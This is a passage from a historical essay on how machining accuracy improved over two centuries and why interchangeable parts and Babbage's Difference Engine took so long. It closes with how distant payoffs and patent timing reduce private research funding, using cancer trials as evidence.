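Circles work in much the same way, since the steps around one must add up to exactly one turn. For a scale-marking machine at Cornell University, a Professor Rogers turned a wheel repeatedly by the same small step and checked whether the last step ended at the starting mark. If a full turn takes 360 steps, an error in the step adds up to 360 times its size after one turn and 1,800 times after five. Engineers at the electrical company Westinghouse used averaging to mark out a turntable 14 feet across. The scale on their surveying instrument was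 slightly uneven, so for every division they measured the same angle on many different parts of the scale and took the average. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings make it ten times smaller.

Toolmakers can also measure an error and cancel it. A lathe's lead screw drives the cutting tool along the work, so any unevenness in it reappears in every screw the lathe cuts. A toolmaker can measure where the lead screw runs ahead or behind and shape a metal strip to match. As the tool moves, a lever following the strip slightly turns the nut on the lead screw. If the screw advances 5 mm per turn, rotating the nut by a thousandth of a turn shifts it by 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). With this correction, the lathe can cut a screw more accurate than its own lead screw. Computer-controlled machines make the same kind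 of correction in software.

Makers of large mirrors rely on this approach most heavily. Shore's *Fabrication and uses of Ultra-Precision Surfaces* describes a grinder that shapes mirrors up to two metres across to within one or two micrometres. A laser instrument then maps the remaining bumps, and a polishing tool and later an ion beam remove them by spending more time on the high spots. The best one-metre surfaces are accurate to about 10 nanometres, at least a hundred times better than grinding alone achieves.

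With this method, any error in the measurement becomes an error in the part. *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019) gives the average error of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror as only 8 nanometres. But that error was relative to the shape set by the makers' test instrument, which had a lens about 1.3 mm out of place. The edge of the mirror was wrong by roughly 2,200 nanometres, and nobody noticed until the telescope was in orbit.

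### Measurement was a century ahead

For a long time, measurement was far more accurate than manufacture. Historians usually credit Maudslay's bench micrometer, from about 1805, with reading to a ten-thousandth of an inch, or 2.5 micrometres. Machines began to place holes that accurately and routinely about 115 years later, when Swiss and American makers independently invented the jig borer at the end of the First World War. In 1851 Whitworth exhibited a measuring machine that could show differences of a millionth of an inch, or 25 nanometres. Machines that could cut metal to 25 nanometres came only in the late twentieth century, well over a century later.

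These gaps somewhat exaggerate measurement's lead over manufacture. Detecting that two bars differ by 25 nanometres is easier than measuring the length of either that accurately. Skilled workers could also beat the accuracy of the machines of their day by slow handwork, and the jig borer made such accuracy quick and ordinary. Manufacture was occasionally ahead of measurement. *Methods of Machine Shop Work* describes machinists who scoffed at a thousandth of an inch until a micrometer showed that they had been working within that limit for years, fitting parts together by feel.

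It is easy to mistake the accuracy of instruments for the accuracy of factories. In 1944, Scientific American's *Precision for Every Plant* advertised tolerances (the largest errors allowed in a part) of a millionth of an inch on the production line. But *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology* (Swyt, 1992) reports that the best ordinary machining in 1980 still had a tolerance of 7.5 micrometres, about 300 times larger.

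Gauge blocks helped bring accurate measurement into factories. Carl Edvard Johansson worked for a Swedish arms factory and worried that its rifle parts were not interchangeable. Around 1900 he developed sets of steel blocks that combine to make thousands of lengths, and early sets reportedly had errors of about a micrometre. *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016) explains that inspectors used the blocks to check their own gauges. Henry Ford later employed Johansson, because an assembly line works only if someone has checked the parts beforehand.

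Factories commonly want measurements four to ten times finer than the tolerance. The laboratory that checks a factory's instruments needs the same margin again, so its errors must be between a sixteenth and a hundredth of the tolerance. Swyt describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lost this margin. In the 1970s the best ordinary machining had a tolerance of 20 micrometres. This required reference measurements accurate to 1.25 micrometres, and NIST achieved about 1. By the late 1980s the tolerance was 7.5 micrometres and industry needed 0.5, but NIST was still using the same machine. Swyt was arguing for more capable measurement at NIST, so the warning is unsurprising. Factories nearly tripled their accuracy even though NIST's reference measurements did not improve. Measurement has to be good enough, but extra accuracy in the laboratory does not seem to have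 determined how fast machining improved.

### The rate in each period

Machining accuracy improved 400-fold in 144 years, from 1 mm in 1776 to 2.5 micrometres around 1920. This gives an improvement rate k of ln(400)/144, or 4.2% a year. The rate varies more over shorter periods.

| Date | Machine or product | Error | k since the row above | Important customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Wilkinson's boring machine | About 1 mm | – | Steam engine makers |
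| About 1800 | Maudslay's lathe | About 0.1 mm | 9.6% | Engine and machinery makers |
| About 1920 | Jig borer | 2.5 micrometres | 3.1% | Toolmakers for factories |
| 1980 | Best diamond turning | 75 nanometres | 5.8% | Makers of mirrors and optical discs |
| About 1990 | Diamond turning at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory | 25 nanometres | 11% | US government weapons and laser programmes |
| 2019 | Polished lenses for chip printing | 2 nanometres | 8.7% | Chip makers |

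Diamond turning, which dates from the 1950s, is lathe work with a single diamond as the cutting tool. A diamond edge can be sharp enough to remove extremely thin layers of metal.

The first rate is the least certain. Boulton gave no figure in inches, and some popular accounts take the shilling to mean a tenth of an inch, or 2.5 mm. "Several thousandths of an inch" is also vague. Reasonable readings of the two descriptions give rates from about 7% to 15% a year between 1776 and 1800. The average rate up to 1920 is much less sensitive to the starting value, since starting from 2.5 mm raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

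Two other estimates support the faster pace after about 1950. Swyt reports that tolerances were shrinking roughly threefold every ten years, which is 11% a year. Shore, writing around 2009, estimates that accuracy had improved about a thousandfold over the previous fifty years, or 14% a year. Someone in 1920 who extrapolated the rate since 1776 would have expected 2-nanometre errors in about 2090, some seventy years after they were actually achieved.

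Better machine tools help to make better machine tools, and progress did accelerate, but the rate of improvement took well over a century to rise from 3% to around 11%. One reason is that each gain in accuracy exposes errors that were previously too small to matter. A metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres when it warms by one degree Celsius. This hardly matters when the tolerance is a millimetre, but a machine working to 2.5 micrometres over that length needs a temperature steady to about a fifth of a degree. Shore describes machines that float on films of fluid, track their own position with lasers and hold their temperature to within a hundredth of a degree, which are features that a more accurate lathe does not provide by itself.

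### How far the figures can be compared

The table mixes different kinds of error. Wilkinson's figure is for the shape of a cylinder, the jig borer's is for the position of holes, and the last row is for the shape of a lens. The lens figure is also a root mean square, a type of average, so the worst errors are several times larger. For example, Shore reports a ground mirror segment with a root-mean-square error of less than 1 micrometre but up to 5.5 micrometres between its highest and lowest points.

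Small parts can also make a field look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council's *Unit Manufacturing Processes* (1995) lists a tolerance of 1 mm for a car door a metre across and 50 nanometres for a line on a chip that is half a micrometre wide. The line's tolerance is 20,000 times smaller, but it is a tenth of the line's width, while the door's is only a thousandth of the door's width.

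Comparing objects of similar size helps check whether this distorts the long-run rate. Wilkinson's cylinder was 1.27 metres across and had an error of about 1 mm. Around 2009 the best optical surfaces a metre across had errors of about 10 nanometres. That is a gain of 100,000 times in 233 years, or 4.9% a year, close to the 5.4% from the table. The long-run average of about 5% is therefore fairly solid, although the rates for individual periods are rough.

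All these figures are for the best work of the time, and ordinary work can be generations behind. Swyt notes that around 1990 only Japanese manufacturers could fit car doors to within 1 mm, an accuracy Wilkinson had achieved on a similar scale two centuries earlier. The best ordinary machining in 1980, at 7.5 micrometres, was less accurate than a jig borer from 1920.

### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi, who had earlier coined the term "nano-technology", published a chart of the best achievable machining accuracy over time, including projections. It has separate curves for three classes of machining. Normal machining covers ordinary lathes, mills and grinders. Precision machining includes diamond turning and the finest grinding. Ultraprecision machining includes the most exact polishing and the use of beams to remove or deposit material almost atom by atom.

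Taniguchi had earlier used the record from 1940 to the early 1970s to predict accuracies better than 100 nanometres by the late 1980s, and Livermore surpassed that with 25 nanometres. The table below compares his later forecasts with what manufacturers have achieved. The values for 2000 come from Swyt, who presents the same three classes as a trend first reported in the early 1980s. The values for 2020 combine two readings of Taniguchi's chart, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other in a column in the trade magazine Production Machining, *Where Are You on Taniguchi’s Chart?* (2009).

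| Class | Forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2020 | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 micrometre | 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres | 0.5 to 1.2 micrometres on a very good production grinder |
| Precision | 10 nanometres | 1 to 5 nanometres | Shape within 100 nanometres, roughness below 1 nanometre |
| Ultraprecision | Below 1 nanometre | 0.3 nanometres | Lens shape within 2 nanometres; newest chip-printing mirrors need about 0.1 |

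The two readings of the chart differ by a factor of two for normal machining and about five for precision machining, so the chart can't be used for a very exact test. The magazine column also gives a 2009 accuracy for each class, but it takes those values from the chart, so they are not evidence that the forecast came true.

Zhang and colleagues consider the predictions very close to the state of the art in 2019, especially for ultraprecision machining. That is fair for the most advanced products. Mirrors in the newest chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, must be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres, finer than the forecast of 0.3. The older lenses miss the forecast on overall shape, which is accurate to 2 nanometres, but their finer ripples are held to 0.3.

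The verdict is too generous for the other two classes. By the same review's figures, diamond turning produces a part's shape to within 100 nanometres, which is no clear improvement on the 75 nanometres reported for 1980 and up to a hundred times worse than the forecast. Only surface smoothness matches the forecast. Larger or more complex parts may explain some of the gap in shape accuracy, but manufacturers who need better shapes now generally polish the part after cutting it.

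Normal machining has also fallen behind. Machinery Market reports on a firm that was delighted to get a new grinder's working surface flat to 1.2 micrometres. The firm can now grind columns 600 mm long to a straightness of 0.5 micrometres, but it had to put the machine on a thick concrete base with 14 piles reaching into the bedrock. At a threefold gain per decade, these results are eight to about twenty years behind the forecast for 2020. This is one firm working on fairly large parts, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

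Even the trend for ultraprecision machining cannot last much longer. Atoms are 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across, and ten more years at the same pace would reduce the error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres. The error can be smaller than an atom, even if the manufacturer hasn't chosen where each atom goes, because it is averaged over a large surface.

### Whether each step was near and useful

One explanation for this long run of progress is that the next step was always within reach and always valuable by itself. The record supports the claim about value fairly well. Engine makers could sell a tighter cylinder immediately. Bramah needed better tools because even the best hand workers could not make locks to the required quality, and the British navy soon commissioned machines from Maudslay for making pulley blocks. Railways and textile mills followed, then arms factories, car makers and chip makers.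 None of them needed nanometre accuracy as a goal to justify paying for the next improvement.

Accuracy can also pay for itself without any new product. When parts are all alike, assembly workers no longer have to file them to fit. Westinghouse's turntable cut the time needed to assemble the steel cores of its generators and motors to a tenth. Soons and Yaniv (1995), in *Precision in Machining*, cite a list of 19 areas where tighter tolerances bring economic benefits, including less inspection and scrap.

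But these savings run out. *Methods of Machine Shop Work* says that beyond some point further accuracy raises costs rapidly, so a sensible manufacturer keeps asking whether the work is already good enough. This helps explain why car doors are still made to the nearest millimetre while lenses are made to nanometres. For the best accuracy to keep improving, there had to be new customers whose products would not work at the old accuracy. Chip makers are the clearest recent example, because finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, which needs more accurate lenses and mirrors.

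Some of these customers relied on government money. Livermore is a nuclear weapons laboratory, and governments pay for most large telescopes. In Japan, by contrast, ultraprecision machining grew mainly to serve private makers of office machines, optical fibre equipment and chip-making machines (Tanaka, 2001, *Status Quo and Prospet of Ultra-Precision Machining Technology in Japan*). The field could advance on public or private money. For some buyers, the next useful step was faster production rather than greater accuracy. The Keck telescopes' makers produced one mirror segment a month in the 1990s, and Shore calculates that at this rate the roughly 800 segments of Europe's Extremely Large Telescope would take 66 years.

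An advance that was within reach could be delayed for a very long time if it had no customers. Roe reproduces French drawings of a screw-cutting lathe from before 1569 and of a slide-rest from 1772, and notes that Leonardo da Vinci had sketched many modern tools in the fifteenth century. Roe attributes the fast development after 1800 to new demand from steam, textiles and railways, and to experience passed from one workshop to the next, since Maudslay worked for Bramah and Whitworth worked for Maudslay.

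Taniguchi's forecast fits the same pattern, since it held best where chip makers were paying for greater accuracy. But ordinary cutting may have fallen behind because forces and heat distort the metal, regardless of how much anyone spent. The record isn't enough to separate these explanations.

It is harder to show that each step was within reach, because nobody recorded in advance how difficult it would be. The steps look small now partly because we know the solutions. When Smeaton first saw Watt's engine, he reported that there were no tools or workmen capable of making it precisely enough. He knew boring machines as well as anyone and was right about the tools of the day, but he did not see that a stiffer bar with a second support would be enough.

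## Interchangeable parts and Babbage's engines

Watt waited about ten years for an accurate cylinder. Two other goals, both clearly stated, took far longer: guns whose parts would fit one another without adjustment, and a machine that would calculate and print mathematical tables. By the early nineteenth century the best workshops could cut metal accurately enough for either. But cheap interchangeable parts arrived about 130 years after the first famous demonstration, and nobody built a full-size calculating engine to Charles Babbage's designs until 1991.

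### Blanc's fifty locks

In July 1785 Thomas Jefferson, then American minister to France, visited the gunsmith Honoré Blanc at the Château de Vincennes, outside Paris. He described the visit in a letter now published as *Jefferson to Jay Regarding Debt, Postal Service, and Musket Technology*. Blanc had laid out the parts of fifty musket locks, or firing mechanisms. Jefferson assembled several from pieces he picked at random, and they fitted perfectly. An army with such muskets could repair any of them with spare parts. Blanc also hoped to charge two livres less than the usual price, but he had finished only the lock and needed two or three more years before he could supply muskets in any quantity.

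The visit showed that interchangeable locks were possible, but not what they would cost to make in bulk. Blanc's workers still finished the parts with hand files, guided by jigs, which are hard metal forms that limit where a tool can cut. Other gunsmiths hated the project, and according to the BBC's *How interchangeable parts revolutionised the way things are made*, Blanc worked in the castle's dungeons for his own protection. He later ran a factory at Roanne, but the French state withdrew its support early in the nineteenth century.

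American histories long treated the French work on interchangeable parts as a prelude. Baudin (2014), in *Review of “Engineering the Revolution” by Ken Alder*, notes that David Hounshell's standard history of American mass production mentions this work only briefly, while Alder puts it at the centre. Alder attributes its end largely to politics, including a struggle over who should control the gunsmiths' work. Lienhard, drawing on Alder, stresses how completely the French then buried the method. A country could evidently achieve interchangeability on a small scale and then give it up.

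### Whitney's contract

In the older American story, Eli Whitney, better known for his cotton gin, invented interchangeable parts. In 1798 Whitney was close to bankruptcy and the US government feared a war with France. It gave him a $134,000 contract to make 10,000 muskets in two years. He took eight, according to Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, and never achieved interchangeability.

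Commonplace finds no evidence for the legend that Whitney took ten muskets apart in front of astonished officials, mixed the pieces and rebuilt the guns. The historian Merritt Roe Smith told BackStory that Whitney went to Washington to ask for more time and moved complete locks from one musket to another. This tests only whether each lock fits another gun, not whether the parts inside the locks are interchangeable. Jefferson was convinced anyway, and wrote to James Monroe in November 1801 that one could take a hundred of Whitney's locks to pieces and reassemble them from whatever parts came to hand (discussed in Cramer, 2016, *Thomas Jefferson interchangeable parts*).

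Jefferson had handled Blanc's parts himself and knew what to look for, so his mistake shows how easily a demonstration can make a goal look closer than it is. The error lasted until 1960, when the historian Robert Woodbury examined the evidence. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that the idea had come from Europe and that Whitney's factory did not use interchangeable parts. Its workers shaped most of the pieces with files, and the pieces vary too much to be swapped.

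### Hall's rifles and the federal armories

The US Army's Ordnance Department did more than Whitney to bring about interchangeable parts. Smith identified it as the prime mover, according to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who invented interchangeable parts?* (2011). In 1819 the department contracted with John Hall, who had patented a rifle that loaded from the rear, to make a thousand at the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. Hall took more than five years to deliver them because he first had to build the machines. In 1826, after complaints about the expense, the department sent inspectors, who reported that the parts were interchangeable. By 1834 a second maker, Simeon North in Connecticut, was producing parts that fitted Hall's rifles.

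Hall used dozens of gauges to check each rifle, and he located every cut on a part from a single reference point. Suppose a worker measures each cut from the previous one, with an error of up to a tenth of a millimetre. After ten cuts, the last may be a millimetre out of place. If the worker measures every cut from the same point, no cut is more than a tenth of a millimetre out, and no two are more than two tenths out relative to each other. Hall's method therefore improved the parts without requiring a more accurate machine.

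The large armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, applied similar methods to ordinary muskets in the 1840s. In 1854 a visiting British committee chose ten Springfield muskets, one made in each year from 1844 to 1853. Workers took them apart and mixed the pieces, and an armourer rebuilt the guns using only a screwdriver. This was a much harder test than Whitney's, because the visitors chose the guns and the parts came from ten different years.

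Even so, Commonplace holds that nobody achieved real interchangeability until the 1850s, and then only in small arms. Sources disagree about the dates mostly because they define the word differently. At Springfield in the 1840s, many machine-made parts became interchangeable only after workers filed each one by hand until it passed a gauge. Hounshell concluded that such muskets almost certainly cost more than muskets made in the traditional way. The army accepted this because it valued quick repairs in the field.

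"Interchangeable" therefore referred to two goals, and in 1785 Blanc had hoped to reach both at once. The first was to make parts that skilled workers filed to match a gauge, which the armories achieved about forty to sixty years after Jefferson's visit to Blanc. The second, more distant goal was to make parts that came from the machine ready to assemble and cost less than handmade ones.

### What the gunmakers had to learn

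A study of the gun maker Beretta helps explain why the cheap version took so much longer, which financial accounts of the period do not. The Italian firm has made guns since about 1500, and guns have remained much the same kind of object, so changes in how they were made stand out. *From Filing and Fitting to Flexible Manufacturing* (Bohn and Jaikumar, 2005) is a revised version of the study, which Ramchandran Jaikumar first published in *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing* (Ranta, 1989).

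A process is accurate if its average result is close to the target, and precise if its results are close to one another. A skilled machinist with a micrometer can make one accurate part by cutting a little, measuring, and cutting again. An interchangeable part has to fit other parts that the machinist has never seen, so the whole batch must be precise.

Their example of a peg that turns in a hole shows how much precision this takes. Suppose the diameters of pegs and holes can each differ from their targets by up to t. For every peg to enter every hole, the largest peg must fit the smallest hole, so the hole's target must exceed the peg's by at least 2t. Even at that minimum, the gap between the smallest peg and the largest hole is 4t. If t is a thirty-second of an inch (0.8 mm), some pairs will have a gap of an eighth of an inch, and the lock will rattle or fail. If t is half a thousandth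 of an inch, the largest gap is two thousandths (0.05 mm).

Those two values of t come from Charles Fitch's 1880 survey of American gun making, which Jaikumar quotes. Fitch wrote that uniformity had once meant agreement to within a thirty-second of an inch or more, but by 1880 meant half a thousandth of an inch. Interchangeable parts had formerly needed a great deal of filing and still left an uneven joint. The change is about 60-fold, or 1.8 factors of ten. If it took 60 to 80 years, the rate was 5% to 7% a year, somewhat faster than the 4.2% a year by which the best machining improved between 1776 and 1920. Fitch did not date his starting point, so the comparison is loose.

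Maudslay's lathe was already working to several thousandths of an inch around 1800, finer than the hundredth of an inch that Financial History (2023) gives as the requirement for pistols and muskets. But a lathe makes round parts, and a gun's lock consists of small, irregular pieces of iron and steel. Gunmakers also had to harden many of these pieces. Because a file barely cuts hardened steel, they usually fitted the parts together while they were soft, marked them as a set, and then hardened them. Heat can warp the metal, so even a perfectly cut part might no longer fit.

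In *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, Bohn (2005) lists what each new system of manufacture added to the knowledge of how to cut metal. The table combines that list with Jaikumar's estimates of the share of all work spent correcting faulty or unfinished parts.

| System | Date elsewhere | Date at Beretta | Main additions | Share of work spent on correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1800 | 1810 | Precise lathes, drawings with dimensions, micrometers | 80% |
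| American | 1830 | 1860 | Jigs, fixtures, gauges that pass or reject a part | 50% |
| Taylor | 1900 | 1928 | Experiments on cutting, faster tool steel, standard procedures | 25% |
| Statistical control | 1930 | 1950 | Charts that track how a process drifts | 8% |

These are rough estimates for one firm, but they suggest why interchangeability did not save money at first. Half of all work under the American system was still correction. Jaikumar's account of Whitney needs more caution because it relies partly on a popular biography subtitled *Founder of Modern Industry* and credits Whitney with methods that Woodbury's evidence does not support.

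Bohn also grades how well people understand any one quantity, such as the width of a part. At the first grade they can measure it, at the second they can adjust its average, and at the third they can hold its variation to a small fraction of what it would otherwise be. On this scale, the English workshops had reached the second grade. The armories reached the third by using gauges, jigs and inspection, along with a good deal of filing to do what the machines could not yet do.

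Some of the remaining knowledge was easy to get once somebody looked for it. The American engineer Frederick Taylor spent 26 years and between $150,000 and $200,000 studying how to cut metal, and recorded at least 30,000 experiments. He found that pouring a heavy stream of water on the tool let it cut 40% faster, an effect that he said earlier experimenters had ignored. His team made its most valuable discovery by accident, while trying to find out how overheating ruined tools. Certain steels, after being heated almost to their melting point, could cut nearly four times as fast as the best earlier tools. Taylor judged that with the methods he had by the end, he could have learned everything in four or five years.

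Knowledge also spread much faster than it had accumulated. The first country took half a century to achieve interchangeable parts, but the next could do so largely by buying machines and training workers. Beretta took about ten years to absorb each new system, and it bought the American one as a complete factory from the firm Pratt and Whitney. In the 1850s the British government similarly ordered 157 American machines for its armory at Enfield.

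### Sewing machines and cars

Private firms had less reason than an army to pay extra for interchangeability. Samuel Colt's pistol factory in Hartford, Connecticut, had nearly 400 machines in the 1850s, and a visitor whose account Jaikumar reproduces counted about 460 operations in making a rifle. About 600 people made 250 guns a day. But the visitor also saw workers use numbers to match parts for final assembly, which would have been unnecessary if any part had fitted any gun. Colt claimed interchangeability but, according to Commonplace, did not quite achieve it.

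Singer, the sewing machine company, did without interchangeable parts even longer. Hounshell showed that Singer built its business on marketing and on hand-finished machines that sold at high prices. In 1880, when it made about half a million machines, its workers still filed parts to fit. Singer moved towards interchangeable parts during the 1880s, when fitting at that volume had become a serious burden. Its record suggests that a company could lead its industry for decades without armory methods, although older histories had treated the sewing machine as proof that these methods spread quickly because they were cheaper.

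Ford's engineers introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. It needed parts that fitted the first time, because one worker who stopped to file a part would hold up everyone else. Ford could afford the precision because each special machine would make parts for hundreds of thousands of identical cars, and because Taylor's steel let machines cut faster. The labour needed to assemble a chassis fell from about twelve and a half hours to about one and a half. The price of the Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s.

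By then 128 years had passed since Jefferson picked parts from Blanc's bins. Gun making advanced decade by decade if the goal was parts filed to a gauge, but century by century if the goal was cheap parts that came straight from the machine. People used the same word for both goals, so they could not have said which one they were waiting for.

### What the Difference Engine had to do

In the 1820s sailors, astronomers and insurers relied on printed tables of logarithms and similar quantities. People calculated, copied and typeset the values by hand, and made errors at each step. Babbage, an English mathematician, proposed a machine that would calculate and print the values without human help.

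It would use the method of differences, which replaces multiplication with repeated addition. Babbage liked to demonstrate it with the formula x² + x + 41:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between neighbouring values, and each second difference is the gap between neighbouring first differences. The second difference here is always 2, so adding 2 to the last first difference, 8, gives 10, and adding 10 to the last value, 61, gives the next value, 71. A formula whose highest power is x⁷ works the same way with seven levels of differences, so a machine that can perform seven additions per step can tabulate it. No such formula gives logarithms exactly, but a formula can match them closely over a short range, after which the operator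 enters new starting numbers.

Babbage designed two such engines. The second, which he drew between 1847 and 1849, has seven orders of difference and calculates to 31 figures, according to INCOIS's *Babbage's difference engine*. It therefore needs eight columns of 31 number wheels, or 248 in all, and each wheel must carry a one to its neighbour when needed. When a number ends in a long row of nines, adding one has to turn every wheel in that row without a jam or a slip.

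### Why the work stopped

The British government began paying for the first engine in 1823. Babbage hired Joseph Clement, a toolmaker who had worked for Maudslay. By 1833 Clement's shop had made about 12,000 of the estimated 25,000 parts and had assembled roughly a seventh of the calculating section, which worked well. The work cost the government about £17,500, enough to buy about 22 steam locomotives. At the same rate per part, the remaining 13,000 parts would have cost another £19,000. This estimate is probably too high for the parts alone, since the £17,500 included design work and tools, but it leaves out the cost of assembly.

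Work stopped after a quarrel. The government paid slowly and Babbage covered some bills himself, while Clement's charges were hard to check because few other people could do the work. When Babbage wanted to move the project to a workshop beside his house, Clement demanded compensation, and in 1833 he dismissed his men. He kept the special tools, as was the custom of the trade, although the project had paid for them. Babbage soon became absorbed in a far more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, and told ministers about it, which gave them a reason to doubt that the old one was worth finishing. They cancelled the old machine in 1842. Babbage later offered them his second design for it, which needed about a third as many parts, and they declined.

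### Whether machining was accurate enough

Another explanation, often given in histories of computing, was that Babbage asked for more accuracy than the workshops of the time could provide. Nobody involved seems to have said this when the project failed, and two later machines are evidence against it.

Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read about Babbage's engine in a magazine and set out to build a simpler one with his son Edvard. Edvard made a working model in the family home with modest tools. A Stockholm workshop completed a full metal engine in 1853, twenty years after Clement's men stopped work. The engine could calculate and print, and it cost a small fraction of what the British government had spent. But it handled four orders of difference and fifteen digits, so it had 75 number wheels, compared with 248 in Babbage's second engine, and it lacked many of his safeguards against error.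 The Scheutz engine shows that machining was good enough for a useful difference engine, though it doesn't settle whether anyone could have made Babbage's.

In 1985 the Science Museum in London began a project to find out whether Babbage could have built his second engine and whether it would have worked, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*. Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine* (2000) traces the project to a visit by Allan Bromley, a computer scientist from Sydney who had spent years studying Babbage's papers. Babbage's twenty drawings gave no tolerances, materials or methods of manufacture, so the museum's engineers had to supply them. They based the tolerances on surviving parts from Clement's shop, which matched one another to within about two thousandths of an inch (0.05 mm).

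The Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2* records that the museum completed the engine's main section in June 1991. That section has about 4,000 parts and carried out its first major calculation that November. The printing section, which has about as many parts, followed in 2002 and also worked.

This is strong evidence that the design was sound and that parts accurate to 0.05 mm were good enough, but weaker evidence that Babbage could have afforded them. Tech Monitor reported in 1991 that the builders used materials from Babbage's time but modern machining, and that the work took five years and cost £750,000. A modern machine can cut hundreds of matching wheels with little supervision. Clement's workers could match that accuracy, but they had to adjust each part individually to the right size.

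Babbage's difficulty was similar to the gunmakers'. His engine needed long runs of identical parts, but British workshops in the 1820s excelled at making single parts. Jaikumar credits Babbage's book on manufacturing with first distinguishing the "making" of a few articles from the "manufacturing" of many.

### Cost, management and demand

The museum's exhibition blamed political, social and financial factors for Babbage's failure. Those are different explanations, and the evidence for them differs too.

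Cost mattered mainly because it was uncertain. The government eventually spent far more than it had expected, and in 1842 nobody could tell ministers how much more they would need. Bad management explains why work stopped in 1833 in particular. A clearer contract, under which the government owned the tools, might have let another engineer take over. Neither cost nor management explains why almost nobody wanted an engine even after the Scheutzes had shown that a cheaper one worked.

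The Scheutzes sold their first engine to an observatory in Albany, New York, in 1857 for about £1,000. The British government ordered a second for its General Register Office, which used it for a set of life expectancy tables published in 1864, but the machine needed constant attention and produced only part of the tables. No steady trade followed, and the Scheutzes ended in financial trouble. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had already told the government in 1842 that Babbage's engine was worthless. Airy was on poor terms with Babbage, but he also had practical reasons for his view. Human calculators were cheap, and a good table of logarithms, once corrected, did not need calculating again. Around 1930 the astronomer Leslie Comrie finally mechanised the method of differences on a large scale, using accounting machines developed for businesses.

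Weak demand therefore best explains the long wait, though it does not explain the quarrel of 1833. It also explains much of the difference between engines and guns. The Ordnance Department bought thousands of muskets every year, so Hall and his successors could spread the cost of a jig over many guns and learn from each batch. Babbage's customer wanted only one engine, so a jig for a part that appears 248 times would pay for itself slowly, and what Clement's men had learned would benefit nobody unless someone ordered another engine.

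In 1834, both goals were technically near. Clement had made almost half the parts of the first Difference Engine, and parts were already interchangeable between Hall's rifles and North's. But a forecaster trying to predict the dates would have done better to ask who would pay for the next hundred engines, or for a musket that cost more than a handmade one, than to look only at the machining.

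## How nearness to a goal changes the money and effort spent on it

Investors and governments generally spend more on goals that look near, so nearness can speed up a field even if the technical work gets no easier. This works only if people know that the goal is near and can afford the next step. The builders of the fission bomb met both conditions. Ministers stopped paying for Babbage's engine when nobody could tell them how much more it would cost. Fusion researchers had a precise target, but each step towards it cost more than the last.

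### Why distant payoffs attract little private money

A firm values $1 billion in the future at less than $1 billion today, because it could invest today's money elsewhere in the meantime. At a yearly discount rate r, a payment T years away is now worth its face value divided by (1 + r)^T.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 billion in 5 years | Value today of $1 billion in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
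| 3% | $863 million | $307 million |
| 10% | $621 million | $22 million |
| 20% | $402 million | $0.7 million |

At a 10% annual discount rate, moving a $1 billion prize from 5 to 40 years away cuts its present value by a factor of 28, to about $22 million. Even a firm certain of success should spend no more than that on it today.

A goal can look more attractive when its date is unknown than when it is known to be far off. Suppose a project has a constant 2.5% chance of success each year, so that success takes 40 years on average. At a 10% discount rate, a $1 billion prize for success is now worth about $200 million, because it might come early. Funders who are uncertain about the distance may therefore keep supporting a field that they would not fund if they had an accurate forecast.

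Firms also collect only part of what an invention is worth to society, since rivals copy it and customers keep some of the benefit. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, cite estimates that drug companies capture between 2% and 20%. Patents hold off the copying for 20 years, but the 20 years start when the inventor files. Drug companies file before human trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first. A drug that then takes 18 years to reach the market has two years of protection left, and one that takes 40 has none. (US law gives back up to five years for time spent in trials.)

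Delay reduces an invention's value to a firm much more than its value to society. Suppose society values a benefit 5% less for each year it is delayed, while a firm values it 10% less. The firm earns profits from launch until its patent ends in year 20, and society benefits indefinitely. If the launch moves from year 3 to year 18, the invention's value falls by 54% for society and 95% for the firm.

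### What happened in cancer research

Showing that delay deters firms is hard because nobody records the projects they never start. A lack of research might also mean that the science is too hard or that there are few customers. Budish and colleagues addressed this problem by studying cancer trials. Regulators usually want evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer if the patients would have survived for years anyway. The survival rate for a type and stage of cancer can therefore serve as a proxy for the delay before a firm can sell a drug for it.

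Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how funding can differ with a trial's length. A private company paid for the shorter one, which tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread. It took three years, with a median follow-up of about 13 months. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It took 18 years, with a median follow-up of nine years.

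The three economists matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. About 12,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had spread, roughly 10% of whom survive five years. About 6,000 accepted patients with localised cancer, roughly 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. On average, combinations with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

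Governments and charities also prefer quick results, so this alone does not show that private firms are too impatient. But firms reacted more strongly, as the same ten-point difference was associated with about 13% fewer private trials and 8.6% fewer publicly funded ones. Around 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, the length of a patent. All were publicly funded except six, whose recorded dates look like typing errors. The sponsor is unknown for about half of all trials, so the overall private share is uncertain, but the missing data would distort the comparison only if they were related to survival.

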